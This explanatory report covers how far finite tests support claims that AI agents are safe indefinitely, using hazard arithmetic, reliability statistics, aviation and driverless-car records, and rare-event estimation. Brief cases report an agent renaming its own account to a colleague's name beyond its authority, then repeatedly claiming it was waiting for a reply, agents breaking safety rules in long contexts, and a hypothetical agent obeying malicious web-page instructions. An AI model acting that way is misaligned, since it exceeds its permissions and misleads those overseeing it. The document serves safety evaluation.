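# Inferring indefinite safety from finite tests of AI agents

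## What does it mean to say that an agent is safe indefinitely?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, today usually a language model connected to tools and a memory. Developers test agents before releasing them, and every test stops after some number of steps, tasks or hours, but many of the agents have no planned stop. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, describes agents that wake when an event arrives, do some work, save a record of what happened and go back to sleep, in a cycle with no set end. In Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), open-source software written with MIT, the agent never sleeps and keeps generating thoughts between messages.

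A claim that an agent is safe indefinitely covers operation that nobody has yet observed and that has no end date. "Safe indefinitely" can mean several different things, and how much a finite set of tests can support the claim depends on the meaning.

### Agents, episodes and violations

Researchers disagree about what counts as part of an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses the word only for the part that picks the next action, which is the model and the way its developers prompt it. It uses "harness" for the surrounding software, which runs the tools, stores the memory and retries failed steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. This wider meaning is more useful for safety because the harness can go wrong too. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26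 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating model and the harness had then issued a final answer that no model had written.

An episode is one test or run with a defined start and end, where the end may be success, failure or a time-out. A violation is an event that the safety claim rules out, such as deleting a customer's files without permission. Violations are distinct from failures at the task, and Wang and colleagues discuss a run that contains both. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account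 was a violation because the task gave the agent no authority over the user directory, while the waiting did nothing to complete the task but was not a violation.

The test horizon is the length at which a test stops, and the deployment horizon is the amount of operation that the safety claim covers, which may be unlimited. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, recorded the first step at which an agent made the move that ended its episode, and stopped recording at step 20. Statisticians call an episode that reaches the cut-off without that move "censored". Its record shows that the agent had not made the move by step 20, but not whether it would have done so later.

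### How long is a run?

A run's length can be stated in steps, as in "step 20", but Wang and colleagues list several other measures, including tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), clock time and changes made to the outside world. These measures can differ widely. The run with the renamed account lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, the new name and the misdirected message, and Wang and colleagues think those two changes matter most. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens but consist of fairly simple decisions, while RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, sets time limits of up to eight hours. Another problem with step counts is that they partly reflect how much the agent struggles, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

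For many safety claims, the relevant measure of a run's length is the number of irreversible actions in it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and classified 0.8% of the actions as apparently irreversible. At that average rate, a run of 1,000 actions contains about eight irreversible ones. A test of 1,000 file reads would contain none, so it would be poor evidence about irreversible harm.

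The "time horizon" that appears in news about AI progress is different from all of these. It is how long people take to do tasks that an agent completes successfully half the time. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, put it at nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that this measures how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. In early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Anthropic's coding agent was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes.

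### Three claims

We use episodes as the unit here, though the arithmetic is the same for steps or hours. We still need to distinguish three claims. Below, ε is the chance of failure that somebody is willing to accept, such as 0.01.

1. The agent will never commit a violation.
2. With probability at least 1 − ε, the agent will never commit a violation.
3. With probability at least 1 − ε, the agent will not commit a violation within the next H episodes.

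"Never" implies "probably never", and "probably never" implies "probably not within H" for any H. Neither implication holds in reverse. An agent can have a 99% chance of completing its next 10,000 episodes without failing and still be certain to fail at some point after them. If the same ε held for every H, the bounded claim would become "probably never", but ε usually has to grow with H. Only "never" and "probably never" are claims of indefinite safety, though people often offer evidence for the bounded claim as if it supported one of them.

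### Why a test can refute "never" and cannot confirm it

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds a fixed number of them, and another process takes them out. It is a safety property that the first process never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

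Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating for ever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. Call the sequence σ, its first i states σ_i, and the property P. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, every continuation β of σ_i gives σ_iβ ∉ P.

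If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A test shows only a finite opening stretch of an agent's behavior. If the forbidden deletion occurs in that stretch, "never" is false regardless of what the agent does later. If it doesn't occur, it may still happen in the very next state. Tests also leave gaps within the period they cover. Lamport observed that when several processes run at once, events can occur in too many different orders for anyone to test them all. An agent that deals with users, websites and other agents faces this problem from the start.

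A finite record does settle whether a system is safe indefinitely if the system is deterministic, is closed to outside influence, and returns to an earlier complete state, because its future then repeats its past. Agents based on language models usually meet none of these conditions, since they sample their outputs at random, accumulate memory, and act in a changing world. Concluding from a clean record that a system will never act unsafely requires knowing how it works as well as how it has behaved. Lamport's own method was to prove an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves.

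No finite record can refute a liveness property such as "the agent eventually obeys an order to shut down", since the agent might still obey later. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, "the agent shuts down within ten seconds of the order", and a tester with a stopwatch can show a breach. However, an agent can satisfy most safety properties by doing nothing. The newsletter Computer Things points out that such a system avoids doing anything bad but also does nothing good. The agent in the chat program would have had a perfect safety record if it had skipped the renaming and only waited.

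### Hazard and survival

"Probably never" calls for arithmetic as well as logic. Let h_t, the hazard, be the probability that the first violation happens in episode t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through T episodes without a violation, the survival probability, is then

S(T) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) ··· (1 − h_T) = ∏(1 − h_t).

This formula does not assume that episodes are independent, because each h_t is already conditional on a clean past.

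An agent whose hazard is one in a million in every episode has about a 37% chance of completing a million episodes without a violation (0.999999 raised to the millionth power). After ten million episodes, the chance is about 0.005%. If the owner wants 99% confidence of no violation, the agent can run for roughly 10,000 episodes. An agent can reach these totals quickly because what matters is exposure, the total operation summed over all its copies. A thousand copies that each handle a thousand episodes a day complete a million episodes daily and ten million in ten days.

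So any constant hazard above zero, however small, ends in failure. Survival can stay above zero forever only if every h_t is below one and the infinite sum h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + ··· is finite. A hazard of one means certain failure in that episode. The sum must be finite because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), so S(T) is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first T hazards. If that sum grows without limit, S(T) falls to zero. These conditions are also sufficient. If the sum is finite, then from some episode onward the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a violation in those episodes is at most their sum, so the agent survives them all with probability above one half. The chance of surviving the finitely many earlier episodes is also above zero, because each of their hazards is below one, so the product of the two probabilities is above zero.

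It is not enough for the hazard to shrink towards zero. It has to shrink fast enough, as three invented agents show.

| Hazard in episode t | Survival after 1,000 episodes | After 1 million | After 10 million | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million, constant | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent in the middle row becomes safer with every episode but is still certain to fail eventually. The agent in the bottom row has a one-in-four chance of a violation in its first episode, yet half of all such agents would never commit one. Over a test of 1,000 episodes, the constant-hazard agent is far safer than the bottom one. After about 693,000 episodes, it becomes the more likely of the two to have committed a violation, and it remains so from then on.

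Changing a finite number of terms in an infinite sum does not affect whether the sum is finite, and tests sample only the early terms. Even if we knew the exact hazard in each of the first million episodes, we could not tell whether the agent has a nonzero probability of surviving forever, unless something besides the test record tied later hazards to earlier ones.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, apply this reasoning to language-model agents, whose hazard may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose that after any clean history, the hazard at the next safety-critical opportunity is at least some floor, which may vary from one opportunity to the next. If the floors sum to infinity, a violation will eventually occur with probability one. With a constant floor c, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1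 − c)^n. They stress that it is not enough for the hazard to be positive. The theorem is sound, but it does not establish whether a given agent has such floors, and most disagreement about an agent's long-run safety will be about that.

The probability of survival can also level off above zero because the evaluator is unsure what sort of agent they have. If an evaluator thinks an agent is 90% likely to have no dangerous fault and 10% likely to have a constant hazard, their probability that it survives falls towards 90% but never below it.

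### Many short runs and one long run

Exposure is the total amount of operation, however it is divided into runs. A thousand runs of 100 steps and a single run of 100,000 steps have the same exposure. If the hazard is the same at every step of a run, they also have the same survival probability, and evidence from one carries over to the other. If the hazard changes during a run, evidence from the short runs may not carry over to the long one, because they supply a thousand observations of each of the first 100 steps and none of any later step.

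In February 1991, for example, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the computer converted its clock time into a form it could calculate with. The conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the time since the system was last switched on. The error shifted the radar's search area by about 7 metres after one hour and 55 metres after 8 hours. After 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, and the target fell outside the search area. After 100 hours, roughly as long as the battery had been running, it was 687 metres. Switching the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

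In a hundred one-hour runs with a restart after each, the error would therefore never have exceeded 7 metres. Those runs would have matched the Dhahran battery's total running time without recording a failure. The designers had expected the Patriot to move about and operate for only a few hours in one place. GAO also found that two weeks before the attack the Army had Israeli data from an 8-hour run, but officials did not use it to work out when the system would stop being effective. They could have done so because the error grew linearly from a known cause, but nobody has a comparable trend to extrapolate for a language model.

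Something comparable happens in agents. Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, no longer the company's newest model, the same tasks under different conditions. When the safety rule was in the current request or in a short earlier conversation, the model completed the task but broke the rule 1.0% of the time. When the rule was only in a long earlier conversation, it did so 12.4% of the time. If each rate were a constant hazard per task, the chance of getting through twenty tasks without a breach would be about 82% at the lower rate and 7% at the higher. Other things also change over a long run, and not always for the worse. Comparing short tasks with long ones can't recover the pattern of these changes, because, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows, the comparison mixes changes during a run with differences between the tasks.

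Whether two periods of activity belong to the same run therefore depends on what carries over between them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, distinguish episodic tasks, in which each episode starts afresh regardless of how the last one ended, from continuing tasks, which have no reset. Always-on agents can look episodic because they work in short bursts with long sleeps between, but their memory and their effects on the outside world persist. Like a test of the Patriot just after a restart, a test that begins each burst with an empty memory can miss failures that build up over time.

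## How much future operation does a clean test record support?

Suppose a developer runs an agent through n test episodes and sees no violation. Assume that episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another, and that every episode, in testing and afterwards, has the same probability p of a violation. The agent then has a constant hazard of p.

The probability that all n episodes are clean is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a high p would probably have failed at least once, so a clean record is evidence against high values of p. The usual cut-off is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

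(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper confidence bound, and they call the approximation 3/n the rule of three.

A classical confidence statement describes the test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Here it means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every time. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. To say how likely this particular agent is to have a low p, an evaluator also needs a view about p from before the test.

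After 3,000 clean episodes, the bound on the violation rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 is also consistent with the record. At that rate, a million episodes of deployment would produce 1,000 violations on average. If twenty developers each tested an agent with that rate for 3,000 episodes, about one of them would see no violations.

### The ratio of testing to deployment

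Let H be the number of episodes in the deployment and ε the largest expected number of violations that the owner will accept. The owner needs pH to be at most ε. Since the tests only show that p is probably no more than 3/n, the owner needs 3H/n to be at most ε, which gives

n ≥ 3H/ε.

If ε is 0.05, the developer needs 60 clean test episodes for every episode of deployment. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so this much testing also supports the bounded claim that the agent will probably not commit a violation within H episodes.

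| Acceptable expected violations | Clean tests needed per deployed episode | Deployment that 3,000 clean tests support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 episodes |
| 0.05 | 60 | 50 episodes |
| 0.01 | 300 | 10 episodes |

The right-hand column shows the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the record supports the required level of safety. It is always shorter than the test if ε is below one. If copies of an agent together complete a million episodes a day, the developer would need 60 million clean tests to cover the first day at ε = 0.05, and about 22 billion to cover a year. A single violation during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 58% more tests to support the same claim.

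The number of tests required, n, grows with H, so no finite number is enough for an unlimited deployment. Sampling methods that steer tests towards rare failures can reduce n considerably, but n still grows with H.

### What a prior belief contributes

The factor of 60 comes partly from using two margins. The calculation takes the worst value of p that the tests don't rule out, then requires a small chance of violation at that value. A Bayesian calculation instead gives a single probability. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it on the results.

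If the prior is uniform, so that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the chance of m further clean episodes after n clean ones is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With m = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). When m equals n, the chance is about one half, so an agent with 3,000 clean episodes has roughly even odds of completing another 3,000. For a 95% chance, m can be no more than about a nineteenth of n, or 157 episodes in this case. The chance of a million further clean episodes is 0.3%, and as m grows without limit the chance falls to zero.

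A uniform prior treats an agent as being as likely to fail in more than half of its episodes as in fewer than half, and it gives only a 0.1% chance to failure rates below 1 in 1,000. Few developers would believe that about an agent they had built with care. Salako and Zhao consider three other priors, all with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but with the probability spread differently. The table shows the results of applying each one to the same 3,000 clean tests.

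| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Further episodes with even odds of no violation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% (uniform prior) | 3,000 |
| 60% | 9,500 |
| 63% | 13,000 |
| 83% | 4.1 million |

The prior in the third row has the same effect as adding about 10,000 clean tests, which nobody ran, to a uniform prior. The last row reaches millions because its prior puts most of its weight on rates far below 1 in 10,000, where 3,000 tests would be clean almost regardless of the exact rate. So when an evaluator says that a short clean record supports a long deployment, most of the support probably comes from the prior. The evaluator should be able to say what evidence the prior is based on, such as how the developers built the agent or the record of similar agents.

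All four priors still give a zero chance of surviving forever, because none of them assigns any probability to p being exactly zero.

### The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation faced this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical equipment had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand test rigs running in parallel.

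Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that nobody had a way to show, before a system entered service, that complex software met such a target. They considered statistical testing along with other evidence, including models that extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs, calculations about redundant components of different design, and good engineering practice. Each supported modest claims but became insufficient as the target became stricter. Combining them helped, but the combined evidence still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. They advised admitting the limited confidence, setting a less strict requirement where society would accept the risk, or not deploying the system.

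In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote would not remove the need for an enormous amount of testing. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would very rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but according to Butler and Finelli, engineers could not confirm independence at such low rates without that testing.

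Some engineers argued that, because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify aircraft software by how its makers had developed it rather than by demonstrated reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, replied that good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability, and that there was little hard evidence of how much it raises the chance of achieving it. They also denied having set a universal limit on what anyone can show, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per use, although other writers often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. If the owner of a coding agent will tolerate one wrongly deleted file in 10,000 sessions, 30,000 clean sessions are enough to support that rate, and developers can run that many.

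The retrospective's discussion of simulation applies more directly to AI agents. By 2011, faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini thought this helped, but that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the procedure that marks each result catches every failure. A developer who runs a language-model agent through ten million simulated episodes without a failure is in the same position. The rule of three bounds the failure rate at 3 in 10 million, but that bound is only as reliable as the simulated websites and users and the software that looks for violations.

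### The driverless-car record

Cars are the clearest example of a fleet accumulating as much experience as this arithmetic requires. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, so test driving before release could hardly supply the evidence.

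Ten years later, a commercial service has nearly covered that distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This does not pass Kalra and Paddock's test. The published category, "serious injury or worse", combines deaths with serious injuries, and Waymo said earlier in 2026 that it did not report fatal crashes separately because its mileage was still too small for a statistically significant result. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. That is at the bottom of the range for human drivers since 2014, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives as 1.1 to 1.4. One death would raise the bound to 1.75 and the distance needed to match the 2013 rate to about 435 million miles.

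The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death. Its own cars had about three, including crashes that were other drivers' fault. The 95% interval for the underlying average, which accounts for chance variation in such a small count, is 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, if the human benchmark is right.

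The human benchmark is harder to check because people do not report many of their crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones. The largest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) adds that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

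In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Carrier Management (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin a small sample showed a slightly higher rate than for human drivers.

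Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. But their rate of crashes with serious injury or death is above zero. If that rate stays the same, the expected number of such crashes over the next 271 million miles is about three, and the chance of having none is only about 5%. The rate can be used to predict future crashes only if the cars and roads stay similar. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, so the newest version has driven only part of the total. The comparison also leaves out freeways because the cars have driven few miles there.

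### When the test mix differs from use

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of episodes in the test, so it carries over to deployment only if each kind of situation is as common in testing as in use. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, call the frequencies found in real use the operational profile and say that testers should draw their cases at random from it. Rates can differ greatly between settings. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so using the Phoenix rate for San Francisco would give an underestimate by a factor of more than three.

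The same error can occur even when the test record is clean. Suppose an agent encounters a web page with a malicious instruction in one real session in ten, and obeys one such instruction in twenty. It then commits a violation in one session out of 200. The testers, however, include a malicious page in only one episode out of 1,000. Their 3,000 episodes contain about three such pages, and there is an 86% chance that they see no violation. If so, they would report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which is one-fifth of the true rate in use.

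Calculating a separate bound for each kind of episode would have exposed the problem. Only three episodes contained malicious pages, so the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% for that kind, and the testers would have seen that they knew almost nothing about it. This method works only for the kinds of episode the testers think to separate.

### When episodes are correlated

Test episodes can also depend on one another. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks 30 times each and counts 3,000 episodes. If the agent's success depends entirely on the task, the repeats add no information, so the evaluator has only 100 independent observations and the bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Salako and Zhao point out that independence is more plausible when the system and its surroundings return to the same state between uses. An always-on agent with persistent memory does not return to the same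 state.

To measure the effect, Salako and Zhao use the Klotz model, which adds one number to the earlier calculation: λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean tests becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1).

If λ equals p, a failure does not change the chance of another, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts that last ten tests on average. Then 3,000 clean tests provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. If λ is 1, the system either fails or passes every test. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, regardless of the number of tests.

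Evaluators seldom know λ, so Salako and Zhao examine what happens when an evaluator only doubts that the tests are independent. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the lowest confidence given by any prior compatible with what the evaluator is willing to state. In one example, the evaluator assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and another 5% to negative correlation. As clean tests accumulate, confidence that the failure rate is acceptably low at first rises almost as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero.

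This odd result arises because a system with any nonzero failure rate should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so a long enough clean record becomes improbable even for a very reliable system. If the tests are perfectly correlated, the record remains probable. After enough clean tests, the best remaining explanation is that the tests don't reveal failures, perhaps because they are all easy or because the checking procedure misses violations. Confidence can instead level off above zero if the evaluator allows that the system may have no faults.

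Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In an example from Salako and Zhao's later paper, a system that certainly has some faults passes 100,000 tests. If the evaluator is sure the results are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If they assign a 0.35% probability to positive correlation between results, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

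These are worst-case results. They assume that all of an evaluator's doubt about positive correlation falls on its most damaging form, perfect correlation with a failure rate just above the acceptable limit. Few evaluators would hold exactly that belief. The model also assumes a constant failure rate, so it leaves out software updates, which could raise or lower that rate. Still, the results show that an evaluator with a long clean record may learn more from checking the tests than from running more of them.

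The evaluator can plant known violations in the transcripts and count how many the checking procedure finds. If it finds a fraction d of them, and real violations are equally easy to detect, the upper bound becomes 3/(nd). A procedure that catches half of all violations doubles the bound. The evaluator can also run a deliberately flawed agent through the tests and see whether it fails, to find out whether they are too easy.

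A few failures can also help, since a record that contains both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty as further clean tests accumulate, although this takes a great deal of testing and requires that the evaluator's initial belief in correlation was not too strong. In their driverless-car example, an evaluator who doubts independence can eventually be more confident in a system that failed a few times than in one that never failed.

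## How are failures too rare to appear in tests estimated?

A clean record of n tests shows only that the violation rate is probably below 3/n. An owner who plans millions of episodes would like to know the rate itself, and plain sampling is a very slow way to find it. If k of n test episodes end in a violation, the natural estimate of the rate p is k/n. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives its relative error:

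√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A tester who runs n episodes, each with probability p of a violation, expects to see np violations. Estimating p with an error of 10% requires about a hundred violations, so if a violation happens once in ten million episodes, the tester needs about a billion episodes.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a model given random text picks one particular token as the most likely next token. Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that Wu and Hilton got their true values by running small models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. That many inputs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so its "true" value has a relative error of 48%.

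### Importance sampling

One way to reduce the cost is to test a different agent. The tester builds a version that commits the violation often, which statisticians call the proposal, and then corrects for having used it. Write p(y) for the probability that the real agent produces a run y, q(y) for the probability that the proposal does, and Φ(y) for a marker that is 1 if the run contains the violation and 0 if not. The tester samples N runs from the proposal and computes

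p̂ = (1/N) Σ Φ(y) p(y)/q(y).

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the run's weight. The estimate is correct on average because the proposal produces y with probability q(y), which cancels the q(y) in the weight and leaves the sum of p(y) over all violating runs. This holds as long as the proposal can produce every violating run that the real agent can.

Suppose the true rate is one in ten million, and the proposal makes every violating run five million times likelier, so that half of its runs commit the violation. Each violation then has a weight of one in five million. A hundred runs contain about fifty violations, which is enough to estimate the true rate with a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need a billion runs for the same precision.

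Such a proposal is hard to find. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a run is a product of one ratio per token, and small discrepancies compound. If the two models differ by 5% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of 11 after 50 tokens and by a factor of about 10²¹ after 1,000. When weights vary that much, a few runs dominate the average. Users and websites don't add to this problem if they react to the same actions in the same way under both models, because their probabilities then cancel out of the ratio.

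*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the proposal distribution by retraining a copy of the model being tested. The training maximises a "surrogate", a score that rises as the model gets closer to producing the event, minus a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities at each token. Without the penalty, the copy would produce the event in only a few easy ways, but if the penalty were too strong, it would hardly produce the event at all. The procedure therefore adjusts the penalty's strength during training according to how uneven the importance weights are.

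To check the method, Yang and colleagues needed very rare events with known probabilities. Most of the 319 events they used were the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in a short output, but they also included combinations of three tokens and text that a simple classifier rates as profane. For a single token, a tester can generate ordinary outputs and add up the probability that the model gave to that token at each position, stopping if the token appears. Every output contributes to the reference value for the event's probability, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the reference values had relative errors of about 1%.

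The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. By the rule of three, plain sampling needs about 3/p samples for this when an event has probability p, because the estimate is zero if the event never appears in the samples. All rows are for GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters.

| Event | True probability | Plain samples | Samples from the proposal | Computing cost, including training |
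| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rare token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times lower |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order, within 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| The same three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
| "the", "was", "and", in that order, within 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |

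The method is most useful for very rare events, because training a proposal takes the same amount of compute however rare the event is. For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates were off by no more than a factor of about 15, averaged across events, with only 128 samples per estimate. Errors were larger on the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

These savings are large, but the test setting was easy. The models are far smaller than those in current agents, the outputs are at most 50 tokens long, and when the event is the appearance of a particular token, that token's probability is an obvious surrogate. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary earlier step, such as issuing a delete command. In their early experiments, the method tolerated a surrogate broader than the event, but the error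 grew with the mismatch.

### Splitting

Splitting divides one rare event into a series of less rare ones. The tester chooses nested events F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each contained in the one before, with the violation as the last. Then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × ··· × P(F_L | F_(L−1)).

For an agent that might delete a customer's files, the levels might be reaching the customer's server, opening the folder, writing a delete command, and so on. The tester runs the agent many times, keeps the runs that reach the first level, and copies them until there are as many as before. The copies continue from that point with fresh randomness, and the tester repeats the process at each level. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that reached each level from the one before.

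A probability of one in ten million can be split into seven levels, each with a probability of 0.1, that multiply to give the total. With N independent samples at a level, the squared relative error of that level's fraction is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N. When the errors are small, the squared errors of the seven levels add up to 63/N. A relative error of 10%, or 0.01 when squared, therefore requires 6,300 samples per level, or 44,100 in all. That is about 23,000 times fewer than the billion needed for direct sampling. Real savings are smaller because copies of the same run resemble one another and so provide less information than independent runs.

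The tester also needs a way to tell which unfinished runs are getting closer to a violation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method related to splitting that biophysicists use to simulate proteins. The method starts many responses and gives each an equal share of a total weight of one. At regular checkpoints it sorts the unfinished responses into bins, copies some and drops others so that every bin holds about the same number, and divides each bin's total weight equally among its members. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished responses that show the event. Every token comes from the original model, so the method needs no proposal. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins, though poor bins make it more variable.

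That variability can be large. In one test, TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, continued a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet, and the rare event was a result that a classifier rated highly toxic. About a million plain samples produced only 13 toxic stories, which gives a probability of 1.24 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 28%. Runs of 14,336 samples with one of the best binning schemes averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000. A single run is therefore unreliable, and Liu and colleagues put the gain over plain sampling at about a factor of two.

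Whether the method beat plain sampling depended on the binning scheme. When Liu and colleagues sorted unfinished stories by toxicity score alone, it did worse, probably because the first few words of a story seldom indicate how it will continue. The better schemes first grouped stories by the model's internal representations and later switched to the toxicity score. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a more capable model, on harmful requests. Their estimates were off by 14% for disinformation (true rate 2.6%), 16% for hate and harassment (3.8%), and 26% for illegal goods (0.25%). These events are far more common than the failures for which such methods are needed.

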